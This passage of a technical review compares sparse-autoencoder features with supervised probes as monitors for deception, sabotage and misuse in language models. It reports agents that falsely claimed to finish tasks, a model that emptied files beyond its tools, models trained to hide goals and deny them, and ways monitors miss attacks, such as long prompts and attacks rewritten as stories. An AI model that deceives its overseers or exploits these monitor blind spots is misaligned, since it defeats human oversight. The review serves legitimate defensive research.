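Gadgil and colleagues evaluated their ensembles on topics, sentiment, languages and gender bias. These are common in ordinary text, so the results provide little evidence about whether an ensemble would catch rare misconduct at a low false-positive rate. No published study appears to have tested dictionaries trained from several seeds in a monitor for deception, misuse or a similar danger. Such a test could use the same contrastive pairs to choose features from one dictionary and from eight, then compare the miss rates on fresh transcripts at the same false-positive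 rate.

The nearest example is a monitor for business topics. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) combined SAEs from ten layers of Gemma 3, a newer Google model, using the one- and four-billion-parameter versions. The simplest design kept 150 of the 16,384 features at each layer and fed their 1,500 coefficients into a small network. The network labelled each token with one of seven topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare, while the model was generating text.

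The network had trained only on conversations written by another model, but it also worked on text that Gemma generated. Its score fell by at most five points on a hundred-point scale when Mallagundla and Patel inserted irrelevant passages, removed topics or changed the order of sections. Networks that read the raw activations matched its performance only when they were several times larger.

This shows that one monitor can use many dictionaries at once. But the dictionaries covered different layers, so each received different activations, and the result doesn't show whether adding a dictionary trained from a second seed at the same layer would help. The topics were also common and evenly balanced in the data, unlike the dangers that a safety monitor is meant to detect.

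*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a different kind of combination, which joins a monitor based on SAE features with a hand-written rule. The monitor's task is to track which of two named people is the indirect object of a sentence. The SAE monitor's false-positive rate rose from 1% on familiar sentences to 3% with new content and 4% with new phrasing. Requiring both monitors to agree brought it to zero without missing any cases. However, the rule alone also had no false positives or misses, so the SAE features added nothing on this task.

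## The view that monitors should use supervised probes

Engineers who already know which concept they want to detect can build the monitor with a supervised probe instead of an SAE dictionary. Supporters of this approach point out that SAE training rewards the reconstruction of every activation, so a dictionary gets a feature for deception only if that feature helps with reconstruction. Training a probe rewards detection directly, and for the simplest probes it also gives the same result with every seed.

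### One optimum for given data

The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. Let yᵢ be 1 for a dangerous example and −1 for a harmless one. Training minimises

L(w, c) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + c))) + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe puts examples on the wrong side. The last term is the regularization, which penalises large weights.

When λ is above zero, this loss is strictly convex, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between any two different settings of the weights is lower than the average of their two losses. If two different settings both had the lowest possible loss, their midpoint would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. So as long as the data contain both classes, there is exactly one optimum, and every run that trains to the end reaches it.

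An SAE's loss isn't convex. In the toy model, a dictionary that lists "files" at (1, 0) and then "grading" at (0, 1) is exactly as good as one that lists them in reverse order. Averaging the two dictionaries gives two copies of (0.5, 0.5), which can only reconstruct activations along a single line. Because bad dictionaries lie between the good ones, the dictionary that training produces depends on its starting point.

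The probe's guarantee depends on regularization. Activations cover thousands of neurons, and training sets often have only a few hundred examples, so some direction usually separates the two classes perfectly. Without the regularization penalty, increasing the weights in that direction would always lower the loss, so the loss would have no minimum.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of training data. In the toy model, answer-key hunts averaged (3, 4), and subtracting the average of harmless conversations about grading gave the weights (2, 0). If the harmless conversations had been about files instead, with an average of (3, 0), the weights would have been (0, 4). The two probes are perpendicular, even though neither depends on a seed.

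In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence for deception probes. For each probe, they gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two system prompts (standing instructions to the model), one calling for honesty and the other for deception, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

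Two teams that train probes for "deception" can therefore end up with very different detectors. But unlike with random seeds, they can at least read each other's prompts and examples and argue about which are better.

### SAE features against probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. It used 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. SAE features could help because, if a feature corresponds to a real concept, a classifier that uses only a few features should have less opportunity to learn patterns specific to the training set.

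They used Gemma 2 9B and published SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those features. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

Their comparison simulates an engineer who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the engineer's options would improve performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would fall slightly.

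Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they had expected to favor SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these settings. Monitoring also involves few examples and rare classes, although the dangers a monitor looks for are far rarer than 5%.

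SAE probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An engineer couldn't have predicted this from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

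In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE features on one dataset about biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest value over the whole prompt and, as a baseline, each neuron's highest value. This baseline is weak because single neurons rarely correspond to concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of them. When the baselines also used the whole prompt, through an attention probe that learns how to weight the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

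In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a task closer to safety monitoring. The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. A further 3,850 examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that the probes hadn't trained on.

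A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 SAE features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

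A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC only 0.0018 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted data. The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can therefore contain information that a monitor needs, and a test on familiar data would barely show the loss.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the SAEs. An SAE feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and Smith and colleagues removed such clues before training any of the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation.

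Other results mostly agree. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that those baselines read only one token.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. If dictionaries for language models are similarly incomplete, many concepts will have no feature of their own, and a classifier built from features will have to approximate them.

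### Probes in a deployed system

A probe can do very well on test data that resemble its training data and then fail in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their test sets all differed in some way from the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts as text.

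| | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
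| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that escalate | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. An attack that takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt gets only about 0.1% of the weight in that average.

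Using the highest-scoring token instead causes false alarms, because any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt could trigger one. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

Training on long prompts also works. It cut an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

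The selected probe still misses more than 40% of attacks that another model has rewritten as stories. At its 0.7% false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts, a service handling ten million of them would get about 70,000 false alarms. Google has nevertheless deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on these findings, so the approach is practical at scale. The figures come from the experiments and don't measure error rates in deployment.

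The better probes also depend somewhat on the seed, because they pass each activation through a small neural network first, so their loss is no longer convex. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted error on the test sets by 0.008 on average. The choice of design mattered more. The median seed's error was 0.064 for the averaged linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. Some designs varied widely between seeds, but engineers can choose between the resulting probes directly by comparing them on labelled data.

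### Changes of style

A change in writing style can also make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed four Gemma 3 models to be honest or to lie when answering factual questions. Linear probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a formal academic's. On the largest model (27 billion parameters), the average AUROC fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

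Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.983, and Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data. But the new experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without styled data already averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles. So the change of layer accounts for most of the recovery, and the added styles account for about 0.07. Engineers would still need varied data to find out which layer works.

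It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The 27B probe detected these examples about as well as actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000. It may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception, which would be little help with a model that deceives without being told to.

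The same probe did worse than chance on examples where models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Its AUROC was 0.147, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones.

### A high AUROC with many misses

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a more realistic kind of deception. AI agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications, while facing pressures such as broken tools or conflicting orders from someone in authority. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what had happened. One agent reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails when it had deleted none.

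A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on trajectories (complete records of a task) from Gemini models. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per turn | False reports caught |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

With so few positive cases, the middle figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 71%.

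The false-positive rate applies to single turns, while the detection rate applies to whole trajectories, which average about 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of harmless trajectories. The AUROC rules this out if it was computed over whole trajectories, as the counts of 37 positive and 295 negative cases suggest. The AUROC is the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false-positive rate, so a value of 0.979 leaves an area of 0.021 above the curve. If the probe flags a share x of harmless trajectories at the threshold where it catches 56.8% of false reports, the area above the curve must be at least 0.432 · x, so x is at most about 4.9%. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, or the harmless turns used to set the threshold were unlike those in the test.

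This experiment also doesn't test whether a model's own activations reveal its deception. Zhang and colleagues didn't have access to Gemini's activations, so they ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore had to rely on how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a false report when reading it, which may differ from how Gemini represents the report when writing it.

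### Broader training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the problem of narrow training data by assembling 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including ordinary conversations, deception games and work with tools. In half of the transcripts, the model states something the conversation shows it should know is false.

They tested the probes on agents with a legitimate main task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They used the difference between the probe's scores with the answer "Yes." and with the answer "No.", which cancels out much of the effect of the surrounding text.

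The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of these tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 on another, BashArena. The best monitors that read the agents' actions as text reached 0.977 and 0.976. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor at a 1% false-positive rate. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds using harmless steps from the test data, which an engineer couldn't do in advance.

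Performance was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. This shows that more data helps, but not necessarily that broader data does, because even the smallest training sets drew equally from all 28 families. An experiment that varied the number of families would test that better.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives remain a challenge. On BashArena, where the episodes are long, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect may not know which question to ask.

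Researchers trained models to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The text of such a denial doesn't reveal whether it is a lie, since an honest model would say the same thing. Probes separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The activations therefore contain information about a lie that the text lacks. But a simple baseline, the model's own probability of admitting the lie when asked, had about the same median AUROC (0.913, versus 0.908 for the probe).

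### One deception probe or several

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to make a single probe broad enough to detect many kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues instead argue for using several specialised probes. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
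| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard honest/deceptive prompts | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

For each dataset, Natarajan and colleagues ran all the specialised probes and reported the highest score, so the 0.108 is an upper bound on what choosing among these probes could achieve on these datasets. An engineer must choose a probe before seeing the results, and in deployment may not know which type of deception will come next.

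Part of the gain is also luck. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, and measurement error shifted each score independently by about 0.03, the highest score would average about 0.75. The effect is smaller for the real probes because their scores are correlated.

Luck doesn't fully explain which probe scores best on a dataset. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. But it was among the three best probes for only half of them. Several of the supposedly specialised probes gave very similar scores, so the set contains fewer than 16 distinct detectors.

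One dataset also accounts for about 30% of the total gain. On its questions, where models lie about known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the best specialised probe scored 0.697.

Even 0.797 is too low for an alarm with few false positives. Natarajan and colleagues reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets by training on part of each dataset and testing on the rest. Some of the improvement may come from quirks of the datasets, but it suggests that realistic examples of the danger help more than a well-chosen prompt pair.

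Running several probes at once also has a drawback, because each one adds its own false alarms. Zhang and colleagues combined their probe for false claims with probes for concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. At a 2% false-positive rate per turn, the combination caught 14 of 39 deceptive trajectories. The probe for false claims had caught 21 of the 37 trajectories it was meant to catch. Almost all the positive cases were false claims, so the other two probes had little to find. Specialised probes are more promising when each covers a danger that actually occurs and that the others miss.

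### What a dictionary can still contribute

Defenders of dictionaries can accept nearly all of this and still object that a probe detects only what someone has thought to label. A dictionary can suggest categories that nobody has thought of. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview emptied files it had no tool to delete, the feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" drew attention to the episode. Nobody is likely to have collected examples of that kind of episode beforehand.

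Kantamneni and colleagues found a more modest example in a dataset for telling human text from AI text, where one of the most useful SAE features responded mainly to full stops. They checked the data and found that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. Any probe trained on this dataset could score well by using the last character.

They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest, so an SAE is not essential for checking a dataset. However, this method needs a trained probe, so someone must already have chosen a concept and labelled examples of it. It also gives a single list of high-scoring passages for the whole probe, while an SAE can separate several clues that the probe combines.

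SAE features can also expose wrong labels, because SAE training never uses the labels. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often conflicted with the labels and seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature was more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels, which had learned some of the errors. Ordinary logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, so the SAE was again helpful but not necessary.

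An SAE can only help people discover concepts that its dictionary contains, and Anthropic's SAE had no feature for awareness of a grader. Even when a feature exists, someone must notice it and interpret it correctly. The best-documented successes so far involve flaws in datasets and individual transcripts, and they don't show how many important concepts were missed.

The evidence favours using dictionaries to find concepts and probes to raise alarms. An engineering team could combine them as follows:

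1. Run one or more dictionaries over a varied sample of transcripts, and look for unexpected features in those where the model behaved oddly.
2. Read the transcripts and decide whether a feature points to a real danger. If it does, write a definition that doesn't depend on the feature.
3. Collect examples that fit the definition, including some where the feature is inactive. Otherwise the probe may only learn to copy the feature and its blind spots.
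4. Add harmless examples that resemble the danger, and vary the language, style and length of both groups.
5. Use SAE features, or an ordinary probe's highest-scoring passages, to check the data for shortcuts such as the question marks.
6. Train the probe on the raw activations and measure its errors on data from a different source.

With this arrangement, retraining the dictionary doesn't change which transcripts raise an alarm. When the developer updates the model, engineers have to retrain and retest the probe, but they can reuse many of the labelled examples by running them through the new model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same collection to train probes for nine models. Reusing examples works best when the transcript itself shows what is false. If the label depends on what a particular model believes, as with the hidden goals, engineers have to check it again for each new model.

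The seed still affects which dangers the team discovers. If a dictionary lacks a feature for some kind of misconduct, the team may not think to collect examples of it, and then they won't train a probe to detect it. Combining several dictionaries is more useful for discovery than in the alarm, because a spurious feature then takes the team some time to read instead of causing false alarms every day.

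## Whether reproducibility is necessary, and whether it is enough

A team can avoid variation between seeds by training one dictionary and freezing it. The team then picks features and measures their error rates on labelled cases. If the "sabotage" feature catches 97% of sabotage and flags one harmless transcript in 10,000, those figures stay the same even if no other seed would have produced that feature.

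This objection works because a frozen feature, like a probe, is a fixed function that takes an activation and returns a number. Suppose the team tests it on 300 fresh cases of sabotage and it misses none. The true miss rate is then below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the test cases resemble those in deployment. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the feature recurs in other runs.

The team does need test cases that it didn't use to choose the feature, but it can collect those without making its dictionary reproducible.

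Stability might still be informative when deployment differs from the test cases, as it usually will. A feature that recurs in every run may be more likely to keep working on unfamiliar text. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies of stability mostly measured directions, reconstruction and label scores, and didn't measure detection on shifted data.

### When the model changes

Developers rarely keep a model fixed for long, and an update may force them to retrain the SAE. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) advises engineers to tie each SAE to the exact model version and data on which they validated it, and to validate it again whenever they retrain it. When Bal repeated an experiment with the same settings but tighter control over the order of the arithmetic, training ended at different weights and the number of faulty features changed.

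A reproducible feature takes less work to find again after retraining. If a monitored feature appears in 75% of runs, engineers who have kept their labelled cases will need 1.3 training runs on average to find it, compared with 20 if it appears in 5% of runs.

Reproducibility saves effort, but the measurements of reappearance probability all hold the model fixed, so after a model update the team still has to validate even a feature that recurred in every run.

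### Gaps that validation doesn't reveal

Validating five features shows how well those five work. It doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a feature for another danger, unless the team also has labelled cases of that danger and notices that no feature detects them. This problem exists even if the model never changes.

The team can use a second dictionary to estimate roughly how many features are missing. Suppose they find ten danger-related features in each dictionary, with six in common. The second dictionary contains 60% of the features found in the first, so it probably contains about 60% of all such features, which puts the total near 17. The team has found 14, so about three are missing from both dictionaries. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals and counting how many they catch again. The estimate is too low when some features recur much more often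 than others, as they do in SAEs.

This reply to the frozen-dictionary objection is good, but it supports wider coverage more than reproducibility. A dictionary that came out the same with every seed could still lack a feature, for instance because it was too small, and comparing runs would then suggest that nothing was missing.

### Checking from outside

Outsiders who can't reproduce a dictionary can still check some claims about it. To test a company's claim that its detector misses 2% of sabotage, they need the frozen dictionary, access to the model and their own labelled cases, but don't need to retrain anything.

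Even for a fixed model, reproducibility matters if the company makes a claim about the model itself, such as that it represents sabotage separately from carelessness.

An outsider who needs exactly the same dictionary needs its weights, because retraining from the published seed may not reproduce it. Bal trained the same SAEs on Linux and Windows with the same seeds and software version. The two builds round numbers slightly differently, and for a poorly trained SAE this changed the number of recovered features from 18 to 19.

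The objection therefore holds for an alarm on a fixed model, so a team can do without reproducibility if it tests the alarm and looks for gaps. A reproducible feature needs the same tests, because it can appear in every run and still be a poor detector.

### Feature absorption

In absorption, as with the toy model's "files" feature, a specific feature is active in place of a general one. SAE training can reward this. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along a direction u and "lion" along a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. The word "lion" involves both, so its activation is u + v. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it:

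| Dictionary | Features | Coefficients for "lion" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | u and v | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | u and (u + v)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both also reconstruct "lemon" and "ladder" perfectly, using u alone. But the absorbing dictionary has a smaller L1 penalty, and it uses only one of the K places in a TopK SAE. Training therefore favours it, even though its "starts with L" feature is inactive on "lion". Someone who reads the passages where that feature is active will see only words that start with L, so the label looks correct.

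Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption in 2024. According to Bal, they found it in SAEs trained on real language models, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity didn't remove it.

Because the loss is the same for every seed, the same gap may well appear in every run, and comparing directions won't reveal it. Two absorbing dictionaries match perfectly. Even an absorbing dictionary, with directions u and (u + v)/√2, and a separate one, with directions u and v, pass the usual test, which requires a cosine above 0.7. They share u, and the cosine between v and (u + v)/√2 is 0.707.

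A general "deception" feature could be inactive when the model fakes a test result, because the dictionary has a more specific feature for faked results. A team that watches only the general feature would miss these cases. A broad validation set might contain too few of them to reveal the problem, so the team should measure the miss rate separately for each kind of deception it knows about.

### Feature sensitivity

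Absorption is one reason why a feature can miss examples of its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses without trying to identify their cause. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it, and they estimate it as follows:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature.
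2. Show them to a language model, without any description of the feature, and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of texts on which the feature is active.

They applied this to a published SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9, so people would normally consider them interpretable. But 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

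The language model might have written poor examples. To check, people compared new texts with a feature's original passages without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have a higher true sensitivity than their scores. Chance is much less likely to explain the scores of the 23 features at 0.2 or below.

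Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of similar texts that failed to activate a feature roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE. A monitoring team that trains a larger dictionary to fill gaps may therefore get features that each miss more cases.

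These averages may be too optimistic for a monitor. Tian and colleagues counted any activity above zero, while an alarm usually has a higher threshold. They also left out features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, which would exclude most features for rare misconduct.

They didn't test whether insensitive features recur across seeds. But Lim and colleagues found that stable features and their matches fire on largely the same tokens, so the matches probably miss many of the same cases.

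### Plausible labels from random models

Engineers often choose features by their labels, so it matters how much a good label score proves. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used several random versions of each:

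- One had random numbers in place of all its weights, at the same scale as the trained weights.
- Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output, and had random numbers everywhere else.
- A third was the model as it was before its first training step.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so a word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

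For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens in other passages had activated the feature. On Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Among the smallest models, trained models had a clearer advantage over random ones.

The random models' features still had some meaning, because a random network gives each word its own characteristic activation. These features tended to respond to one token or a few. Features in later layers responded to more varied tokens only in the trained models. A feature that fires on the word "bomb" can get an accurate label in either kind of model, but a monitor that uses it is only filtering for a keyword.

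Comparing dictionaries across seeds separates trained models from random ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with their random GPT-2, and the result held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Stability is therefore a useful check that a dictionary reflects something the model learned. But the check compares whole dictionaries and doesn't show that a particular stable feature detects what its label describes.

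### Features that respond to too much

A monitor also needs features that stay inactive on harmless text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. They measured a feature's contribution to an input x by its dominance:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

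Here fᵢ(x) is the coefficient of feature i, and the sum covers all features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs they account for more than 30%.

In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the features that fired most often also matched best across runs. Dominance differs from firing frequency, but the two results suggest that some highly reproducible features respond to a mixture of concepts and would make poor alarms.

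A label test may also never activate a rare feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. There is a 90% chance that it never fires in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, in which case the test couldn't show that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. If the feature responded to sabotage instead of Socrates, a monitor using it would raise an alarm whenever someone mentioned Los Angeles.

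### There may be no single correct dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued against the idea that there is one correct set of features to find. If they are right, there is less reason to aim for the same features in every run. In Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of the argument, features vary with dictionary size, and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for deception, while a larger one has separate features for invented test results and false claims of having finished a task. Which division is better depends on what the monitor is for.

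*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason to expect different seeds to produce different sets of features. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. If a concept occupies several dimensions instead of a single direction, several sets of features may describe it equally well.

Suppose a model represents the months as points around a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at 0 degrees. One run learns features for January, May and September, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another learns March, July and November, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly with at most two features, and both have the same average penalty. But the closest features in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature in one run has a match in the other.

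In the second run, the March and November features still encode January by activating at equal strength. A detector that reads both features could recognise January, and so could a probe on the raw activations. If dangerous concepts have this kind of shape, a monitor can work well with features that never recur. How many dangerous concepts do have it is an open question.

The example also shows that agreement between runs can be weak evidence. A training method that always placed one feature at January would make the runs agree, even though January has no special status in the model.

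### Whether a feature affects behaviour

A feature is causally involved in a behaviour if changing the feature changes the behaviour. Bal tested this in a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions. The model dropped ten of the concepts and represented the other 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on its activations, paired each concept with the closest direction, and ran three tests:

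1. Present the concept alone 500 times and record how often the feature fires.
2. Set the feature to zero and measure how much the concept's output falls, compared with the effect on other concepts.
3. Switch the feature on when the concept is absent, and measure how much the concept's output rises.

In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 paired features never fired for their concept. The paper's abstract presents this 77% as a share of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the 22 are all the pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold. In the repeat of the experiment, which gives a fairer figure, 3 of the 18 features above 0.90 never fired in the poor SAE, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

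All five failures in the repeat occurred because the toy model had placed two concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for that line. Since coefficients can't be negative, the feature fired for only one of the concepts. Bal's matching ignored signs, so it matched the feature to both concepts, at cosines as high as 0.9998. A signed comparison would have exposed this error, which PW-MCC can also miss.

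This blind spot was reproducible. Two of the opposing pairs shared a single feature in both the poor SAE and the well-trained one.

The same features worked well when Bal used them to steer the model. Pushing a feature in the negative direction produced the concept it had failed to detect, with little effect on other concepts. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that a feature can reliably detect a concept.

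Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired for its concept. With so few cases, the true share of matched features that never fire could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. Eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, had the same closest feature. The audit has one author and relies mostly on a toy model, so it shows that a near-perfect match can fail, but not how often this happens in large models.

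A feature can detect deception without helping to cause it. If the feature activates as a side effect of deception, it can serve as an alarm for as long as the two occur together, but later training could remove the side effect and leave the deception. A developer also needs causal evidence before claiming that a feature explains why the model acted as it did. Bal recommends using SAE features only to send cases for closer review, never to trigger an automatic action directly.

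### What benchmarks can settle

A good benchmark score does not guarantee good features, which makes this testing harder to skip. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The audit examined whether scores stay the same when only the test's seed changes, whether they distinguish between SAEs and improve during training, and whether they track true quality on synthetic data.

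Two measures did so badly that Chanin recommends abandoning them:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) has the same design as Gadgil and colleagues' gender-bias test, which removes features linked to a bias and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, its correlation with true quality was −0.64.
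- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers still work. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03.

With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse.

This affects the evidence on ensembles, because it makes the mixed results of the gender-bias test weak evidence either for or against combining dictionaries.

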